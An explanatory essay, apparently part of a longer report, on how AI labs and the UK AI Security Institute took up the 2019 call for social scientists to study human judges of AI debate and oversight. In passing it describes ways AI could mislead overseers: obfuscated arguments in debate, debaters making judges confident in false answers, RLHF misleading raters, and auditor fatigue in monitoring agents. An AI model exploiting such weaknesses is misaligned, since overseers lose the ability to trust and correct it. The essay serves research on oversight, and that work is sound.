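Other cognitive scientists at the company have studied values more than judging. Sydney Levine, a moral psychologist, joined its AI safety research to help align systems with "the plurality of human moral values" (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Sydney Levine*). She was due to leave for New York University's psychology department in spring 2026. Haas, who works in philosophy and cognitive science, is in the company's Responsibility Unit and has written about how to test whether language models are morally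 competent.

Michael Henry Tessler, Ouyang's co-author and a psychologist from the same Stanford group, worked on deliberation. In 2024 he and other DeepMind researchers published a study of an AI mediator that reads a group's opinions on a political question and drafts a statement its members can agree on. Participants judged whether a statement reflected their views, so there was no hidden right answer to find. The head of the Stanford group, the psychologist Noah Goodman, also had a post at Google DeepMind in 2025, according to SCAI's *Noah Goodman* (2025), a speaker's biography that doesn't say what he did there.

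In a later recruiting post, Google DeepMind treats every job on its AGI safety team as "member of technical staff" and says the team isn't looking for any one type of person. There is no separate opening for cognitive scientists. A psychologist could still apply, but the post no longer describes a particular problem for psychologists to solve.

### Anthropic and Meta

Askell's own career moved away from the experiments she had called for. She describes herself as a philosopher who works on AI alignment at Anthropic and previously worked on debate and human baselines for AI performance at OpenAI. At Anthropic she became known for leading the work on the character of the company's model, Claude, meaning the traits and values that its training should give it. This work draws on philosophy more directly than debate experiments did. In her 2018 talk, she had said that philosophy was of limited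 use for those experiments.

She remained interested in debate, and she and Irving are among the many people thanked in Anthropic's 2023 update on debate research. Bowman and his colleagues at Anthropic and New York University continued the programme through human studies and work with AI debaters, but Anthropic does not seem to have built a group of psychologists around this research.

Anthropic instead built a societal impacts team to study AI's effects on society. Ganguli, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, started the team and leads it. The company's researchers have also used Claude to conduct interviews, beginning in December 2025 with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. Since February 2025, its economists have published an index of the tasks people use Claude for, based on samples of real conversations.

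These projects use social science methods on a scale that few universities could afford. They measure how people use AI and how they feel about it. An interviewee may be right that Claude saves time, but the interview can't show whether they would notice a persuasive wrong answer from Claude.

Meta is another example of the turn towards character. Felix Binder, who has a background in cognitive science, works on the alignment team at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to his MATS profile. He studies the "psychology" of models and how to shape their values early in training. Psychologists' training is useful for this work too, though the subject of the experiments is now the AI system rather than the person supervising it.

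### The UK AI Security Institute

Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 call for social scientists, is now chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a biography from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero. Christopher Summerfield, a leading researcher of human cognition and professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, is a research director at AISI.

Summerfield is responsible for societal impacts, which includes the institute's research on persuasion. The alignment team handles debate, Irving's own interest. Voudouris, who finished a doctorate in psychology in 2024, was billed as "the cognitive scientist" on that team in the notice for his February 2026 talk, which suggests that he was the only one. UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff but publishes no breakdown by discipline, so the two groups can't be compared by headcount.

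The institute's first large persuasion study had 76,977 participants, while the main studies since 2022 in which people judged debates, by Parrish, Michael, Khan, Rahman, Liu, Carro and their colleagues, had about 1,200 judges in total. The institute ran none of these debate studies. Participant counts exaggerate the difference in effort, since a debate judge may work for many hours and a participant in a persuasion study for about ten minutes. Even after generous allowance for this, persuasion is much the larger programme.

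The alignment team has mostly worked on the theory of debate and on what a safety case would need, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Voudouris's analysis of juries made experiments on people more pressing, because mathematics can't show whether jurors share blind spots.

In 2026 he and Summerfield proposed a workshop to bring more of their profession into the field. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues called the workshop "a call to arms" and wrote that cognitive science had so far had a "limited role" in how companies develop advanced AI. They cited Irving and Askell's 2019 paper for the same point.

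Their programme shows where the interests of cognitive scientists lie. The organisers matched each of the six talks to one or more of four questions:

| Question | Talks that address it |
|---|---|
| What should AI systems be aligned with? | 5 |
| How can weaker agents supervise stronger ones? | 3 |
| How does interacting with AI change our values? | 3 |
| What do human ratings actually measure? | 2 |

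No talk was about supervision alone, and going by the titles, none was about people judging debates. All six speakers were listed under a university or a public research institute. The organisers planned to end by telling the audience about AISI funding, which suggests they expected much of the work to happen outside AISI.

### Nonprofits and universities

Some of the research closest to the original proposal came from very small organisations. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought and ran its experiments on breaking up arguments, had been a student and postdoctoral researcher in the same Stanford group as Ouyang. The cognitive scientist Gabriel Recchia founded Modulo Research, which ran the experiments on confirmation bias. Ought moved on to building a research assistant, so Recchia is the clearer example of a psychologically trained researcher who kept studying how people supervise AI.

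METR also studies people, but for other purposes. Its researchers time skilled workers on tasks to compare them with AI systems, and in 2025 they ran a randomised trial of how AI tools affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers. Barnes's work moved from whether people can judge AI systems to what those systems can do.

Researchers at New York University, like those at OpenAI, brought in debaters as the specialists for their experiments. A speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* recalled that "we actually hired half of the NYU debate team". In slides from 2023, the NYU team called the project a "fairly intensive many-month effort" and doubted that judges could easily do much better on the same stories. Debaters made the liars more convincing, as Irving and Askell had wanted, but arguing convincingly is a different skill from selecting judges or measuring their biases.

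Other academics study the human side of RLHF. Christian, a writer and researcher, examines the assumptions about human decisions that RLHF builds into its reward models. If people's choices don't reflect what they value, a model trained on those choices will learn the wrong values. This problem falls under the second group of jobs, gathering preferences, and would remain even if every rater could recognize every false argument.

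The most visible new funding for human judges in 2026 went to a nonprofit started by former Google employees. Rishub Jain worked on AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, before joining DeepMind's safety team in 2023. In 2024 he and his colleagues found that people and AI together were only modestly better at oversight than AI alone. The result discouraged some of the team, and Jain left the team and continued the work in his spare time.

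He did so on a small budget. Manifund's *Human AI complementarity for identifying harm*, a funding request, puts the cost of one project at $18,000, 90% of which went to experiments with people recruited online. For the next stage, he and 25 advisers and trainees wanted to spend another $15,000 on human participants, half of the planned budget.

Jain left DeepMind in May 2026 and co-founded Sampura Research with about $11 million in grants and pledges from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The founders plan to build judges that combine people and AI. For example, an AI judge might bring in a person when its confidence is low. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) presents the plan as a counter to using AI to oversee AI. The founders will rank these combined judges against people and AI systems working alone, and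 they accept that AI alone may perform best.

*Sampura Research*, the launch announcement of a nonprofit with 18 months of funding, gives as one reason for starting it that most research on scalable oversight "substitutes LLMs for human judges". A reader replied that this was a strange way to stand out in a field whose basic premise is to extend human oversight, and asked whether Sampura had decided that studying real people was worth the extra money and time.

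Sampura's first openings, in London, were for "founding technical staff". That may include psychologists, but Sampura didn't ask for them by name in the announcement, unlike OpenAI in 2019 and DeepMind in 2022. Jain came to the subject from engineering, which is some evidence against the claim that only social scientists will take it up, though it doesn't show whether engineers run the experiments well.

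### The jobs sorted by question

Twelve people with training in psychology, cognitive science or neuroscience have a traceable job at one of the four companies or at the UK institute. The table places each under the first question they are known to have worked on there:

| Question | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| How well people judge AI arguments and answers | Ouyang (OpenAI), Bridgers (Google DeepMind), Voudouris (AISI) | 3 |
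| What people prefer or value | Slama (OpenAI), Levine and Tessler (Google DeepMind) | 3 |
| How models behave, and their character | Jagadeesh (OpenAI), Haas (Google DeepMind), Binder (Meta) | 3 |
| Persuasion | Summerfield (AISI) | 1 |
| Social and economic effects | Ganguli (Anthropic) | 1 |
| Unknown | Goodman (Google DeepMind) | 1 |

The list omits anyone who never described their work online. Its entries date from different years, and Summerfield's and Ganguli's each represent a whole team. Adding the members of those teams, or Anthropic's economists, would lower the share of people who study judging. Counting Askell, a philosopher, would add one person to the row on character.

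The three people in the first row each worked at a different organisation. Ouyang had moved on to human preferences by 2022, the latest public account of Bridgers's experiments is from 2024, and in 2026 Voudouris was describing his work on juries.

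## Why the call was only partly answered

After 2019, researchers ran experiments on human judges and several AI organisations hired psychologists, but the psychologists seldom ran those experiments. There are six plausible explanations, some given by the people involved and others inferred from dates and job records.

### Models that could debate

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell called for social scientists "particularly for tasks which current ML cannot reach". Part of their plan was therefore temporary, because people would stand in for AI debaters only until AI systems could debate. AI systems became able to do so in early 2024, and the main studies of human judges since then have used models as the debaters.

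The arrival of AI debaters doesn't explain why the first experiments ended, however, because Barnes and Christiano turned away from human experiments at the end of 2020, about three years before models could debate usefully. AI debaters also make experiments on judges easier, since researchers don't have to recruit and train people to lie convincingly. Carro and colleagues needed people only to judge and, in some groups, to discuss the debates. Paying all 507 participants for a full hour at £15 would have cost about £7,600.

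People may also still be useful as debaters. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that models' accuracy decays after a few turns of debate, whereas people can debate for hours. *Cognitive Science*, a list of research that the UK AI Security Institute would like to fund, still proposes having people act out oversight methods that models can't yet carry out.

### Obfuscated arguments and the turn to theory

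The best-documented explanation is that the OpenAI team ran into the problem of obfuscated arguments. Irving recalled in the interview that Barnes and her colleagues kept finding and fixing flaws in debate until they reached this one, and "they stuck on that one". Barnes and Christiano gave much the same account at the time. Better judges would not have solved the problem, because the debaters themselves can't find the false step in such an argument.

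This explains why one team stopped, but not why others left most of the call's questions about judges unstudied. It also supports using human experiments, since they exposed the problem.

Theorists have since created new work for experimenters. AISI wants someone to try prover-estimator debate with human participants. Theorists designed this protocol in response to obfuscated arguments. AISI also wants to know whether cross-examination helps. The OpenAI team introduced it to stop debaters exploiting ambiguous words, but later human studies such as that of Michael and colleagues didn't use it. A third proposal is to make small changes to a debate's inputs and see how much the outcome changes, since researchers may not be able to prove that their oversight protocols are stable.

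Irving has moved further towards theory. He left AISI in 2026, for family reasons according to his essay *Reflections on AISI*, and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its initial list of research areas includes complexity theory, learning theory and game theory but not cognitive science, though the founders say the list may change. His shift to theory is partly due to obfuscated arguments, but he also expects AI systems to speed up theoretical work sooner than experimental work, because a computer can check a proof and experiments on people can't be checked that way.

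### Cost, and training without human raters

Kenton and colleagues gave cost as one of their reasons for replacing human judges in large experiments. Cost does not explain well why so few small experiments were run, since these are inexpensive for an AI company. Time was probably the greater obstacle. The New York University study took many months, and the models its findings were meant to apply to kept improving during that time.

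Training methods changed as well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes how AI feedback replaces or supplements human judgements, with the promise of more data and harder tasks. Developers also reward models for results that a program can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. Irving believes that companies have combined such rewards with models' criticism of their own work since OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. But he said he didn't "know for certain", because he hadn't worked at a company in that period.

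A company that uses fewer human verdicts in training has less reason to employ someone to select and study human judges. This is an inference, since no company seems to have given this reason for not hiring psychologists. It is a plausible explanation for the years after 2022, but the change came too late to explain what happened at OpenAI in 2020.

AI feedback doesn't make human error irrelevant either. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues consider AI agents that do safety research after training on human data. They expect the agents' work to contain systematic errors that nobody notices, because the tasks are hard to supervise. Checking many results wouldn't necessarily help if the human researchers who check them share the same biases. Somebody would have to study those biases in people to know where to look for the errors.

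### Few jobs, and an unusual kind of psychologist

In July 2022, Vael Gates argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that readers had taken the title of Irving and Askell's paper too broadly. Gates had a doctorate in computational cognitive science, had run an experiment with thousands of participants, and had spent several years looking for useful work in AI safety. Gates estimated that the paper described perhaps zero to two openings a year. The right candidate would run experiments on people, program and analyse data fluently, understand machine learning, and sometimes publish in computer science. Most psychologists don't fit that description, let alone most anthropologists or political scientists.

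The evidence about hiring is mixed. DeepMind's 2022 advertisement for a cognitive scientist didn't require experience in machine learning. However, one applicant told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, with no questions about research on people. This is a single second-hand report, but if the applicant's experience was typical, the selection process would have favoured computational skill despite the advertisement.

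The small number of jobs is itself part of what needs explaining, because employers could have created more if they had considered the question urgent. One critic of the post said it confused the jobs available with the work that needed doing, and a commenter thought the field could eventually use 5,000 or more social scientists if funding grew. The demand for computational skill is a better explanation, because it could have kept people out even when an employer wanted to hire.

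Social scientists may also have been reluctant. Gates found running human versions of AI experiments unappealing, because the attraction of psychology was understanding people and this work wasn't really about that. Other social scientists may have felt the same, but nobody has surveyed them.

AI organisations also had other work for social scientists. Public records show them studying persuasion, values, the effects of AI on society and the character of models. It is harder to establish whether this work drew them away from studying judges, because some of them might never have joined an AI company to work on debate.

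The dates suggest that several causes acted one after another. The work at OpenAI ended because of obfuscated arguments, before AI debaters or AI feedback could have ended it. By 2024, AI debaters had made experiments on judges much easier, but researchers could also use models as judges, and most did.

### Whether the experiments needed social scientists

Irving and Askell's fourth premise was that machine-learning researchers mostly lack the training to run these experiments. If so, studies by people with a background in psychology should be better designed. The table compares how the main studies recruited participants and whether they took two common precautions. Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the data, and a power analysis means calculating beforehand how many participants a study needs. A dash means the answer isn't known.

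| Study | Judges | Who they were | Preregistered | Power analysis | Behavioural scientists among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | 194 | Crowdworkers who passed a reading test | – | – | – |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | The most accurate of 32 freelancers | – | – | – |
| Bowman and colleagues | 4 per task | Five non-experts per task, minus one whose unaided score was too high to count as a non-expert's | – | – | – |
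| Michael and colleagues | Up to 19 | Mostly university debaters and the researchers themselves | – | – | – |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Kept from 30 recruits after training | – | – | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | Chosen from 650 people by their views on COVID-19 | – | – | – |
| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | 106 | Freelancers | Yes | – | A cognitive scientist |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 | Readers who didn't know the stories | Yes | – | – |
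| Carro and colleagues | 507 | Recruits from the online panel Prolific | – | Yes | Two at neuroscience institutes |

Of the three teams known to have taken either precaution, one had a cognitive scientist as lead author and another had two authors at neuroscience institutes. This fits the premise, but it is weak evidence because so much information is missing. All three papers also appeared in 2025 or later, so the teams could have learned from the earlier studies.

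Preregistration made the experiment by Recchia and colleagues easier to assess. They had planned to recruit 70 people and then 36 more, but only 67 of the first group finished, so they recruited 39 in the second. They reported a change in payments between the two groups as a departure from the plan, and they labelled their unplanned analyses as exploratory. Readers can therefore tell which results came from planned tests.

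A power analysis helps less if the researchers expect too large an effect. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a "medium" effect. The effect they were testing for was a difference between formats in how they affected judges with true and false prior beliefs. In a simple comparison of two groups, a medium effect is half a standard deviation. When about half of all verdicts are right, that is 25 percentage points, far more than debate's usual advantage of about 10 points over consultancy.

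Judges in Carro and colleagues' study ended up about nine points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. By Hickey and colleagues' formula, detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 500 judges in each group, and the study had 92 and 80. Rahman and colleagues had far fewer judges but ran 448 sessions of each format, enough to detect a 10-point difference if the sessions were roughly independent.

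In other respects, Carro and colleagues designed their study carefully. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect the verdict. The analysis allowed for people's influence on one another when they discussed a debate in the same online room. It also corrected for the number of comparisons, since a team that makes enough of them will find some differences by chance.

A sceptic can point out that machine-learning researchers did much of the useful work themselves, apparently without needing a social science degree. Parrish and colleagues reported two negative results. Khan and colleagues improved on the design of the study by Michael and colleagues within a few months. Wen and colleagues measured how RLHF misleads people, which is close to the danger that Irving and Askell described.

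The best reply is that these teams mostly asked whether one format worked better than another, and treated the judges as interchangeable once they had screened them. Researchers with a background in psychology paid more attention to how judges differ and how they think. Recchia and colleagues tested whether numerate people judged better, and Bridgers at Google DeepMind looked separately at people who trust an assistant too much and those who trust it too little.

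Liu and colleagues, whose training isn't known, also took this kind of interest in their judges. They invited judges to explain their verdicts and classified the explanations in four ways: the kind of evidence that mattered most, any mention of biased arguments, signs of uncertainty, and what the judge thought the task was. Only the kind of evidence was associated with accuracy. Asking judges how they understand the task is still worthwhile, because in one of OpenAI's early debates nobody noticed until the verdict that the judge had misunderstood the question.

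Machine-learning researchers could have asked such questions, so the reply suggests only that they were less interested. The fourth premise therefore looks too strong as a claim about who can run the experiments, but more plausible as a claim about which experiments get run. The 2019 questions that researchers have neglected most, such as whether good judgement carries over from one subject to another, are standard in psychology.

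### The call renewed

In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK government announced grants of up to £1 million for researchers in fields "from computer sciences to cognitive science". The list of cognitive science topics credits Irving and Askell's paper as its inspiration, but only one of the eight problems it lists under systematic human error is about debate. The others include:

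- whether to give more weight to raters who are more confident
- whether raters should discuss an answer before scoring it
- how much time they should take over each one
- which questions they should put to a model to find out whether it is right
- whether people can judge an AI system's reliability from its tone, as they sometimes do with human experts

Carro and colleagues have since provided some evidence on confidence. When they kept only verdicts in which the judge's confidence was at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%. But this left only 27.6% of the verdicts, so a developer would need about 360 to get 100 usable ones. A debater might also learn to make judges confident in false answers, which this experiment didn't test.

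Another part of the list concerns people who audit AI agents. AISI expects automatic filters to pick out suspicious actions and a person to confirm any costly response. Most of what the auditor sees will be harmless, so the difficulty is staying alert as much as weighing arguments. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and an auditor catches 90% of the harmful actions but mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flagged actions would then be harmful, and the auditor might start to dismiss the alarms.

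The fund attracted more than 800 applications and chose 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, which in 2019 had planned to hire social scientists itself. AISI lists cognitive science among the funded fields, but none of the three example projects it describes is an experiment on human judges. One is by economists, whom Irving and Askell had also hoped to recruit, but it uses economic theory to design rules and incentives for AI systems.

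Voudouris and colleagues addressed the profession directly in a proposal for a half-day workshop, published in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 annual meeting. They argued that psychologists have studied errors of judgement for decades, but AI researchers have rarely applied the findings to people who rate open-ended text. For example, adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer. This could matter for RLHF, where raters often compare several answers at once, because a bad third answer might affect which of the other two the model learns to imitate. The programme set aside half an hour for small groups to discuss which experiments would most advance the field.

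The broadest version of the call came in May 2026 from Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*. Irving was one of the five authors. They point out that developers depend on human judgement when they choose training data, collect preferences, audit finished systems and oversee them at work, and that researchers have hardly examined what those judgements are like. They identify five bottlenecks, most of which had some place in the 2019 paper:

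| Bottleneck in human supervision | Place in the 2019 call |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | Central, because debaters could exploit a judge's biases |
| Plural and contested values | Mostly set aside |
| Limited attention and throughput | Mainly a matter of recruiting enough people |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning, or working out what would have happened otherwise | Not among the seven research questions |
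| Expertise-limited verification | Central, as the reason for having a debate |

Irving and Askell concentrated on one person's values because the problem was "already hard for a single person", not because they thought disagreement between people was unimportant. The 2026 paper lists that disagreement alongside mistakes about facts, although the two need different experiments. A researcher can mark a verdict about a detective story as wrong, but has no answer key for a dispute about values.

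The newer call is also less dependent on any one method. The 2019 case for hiring social scientists weakened when debate ran into problems, because debate was the only method the paper discussed in depth. The 2026 case would still hold if one method failed, since people would still choose the data and audit the systems. But it gives a psychologist less guidance on where to begin. Irving and Askell offered a specific game, nine criteria for choosing a task and a single question for every experiment to answer, whereas the newer programme covers nearly everything people do when they supervise AI.
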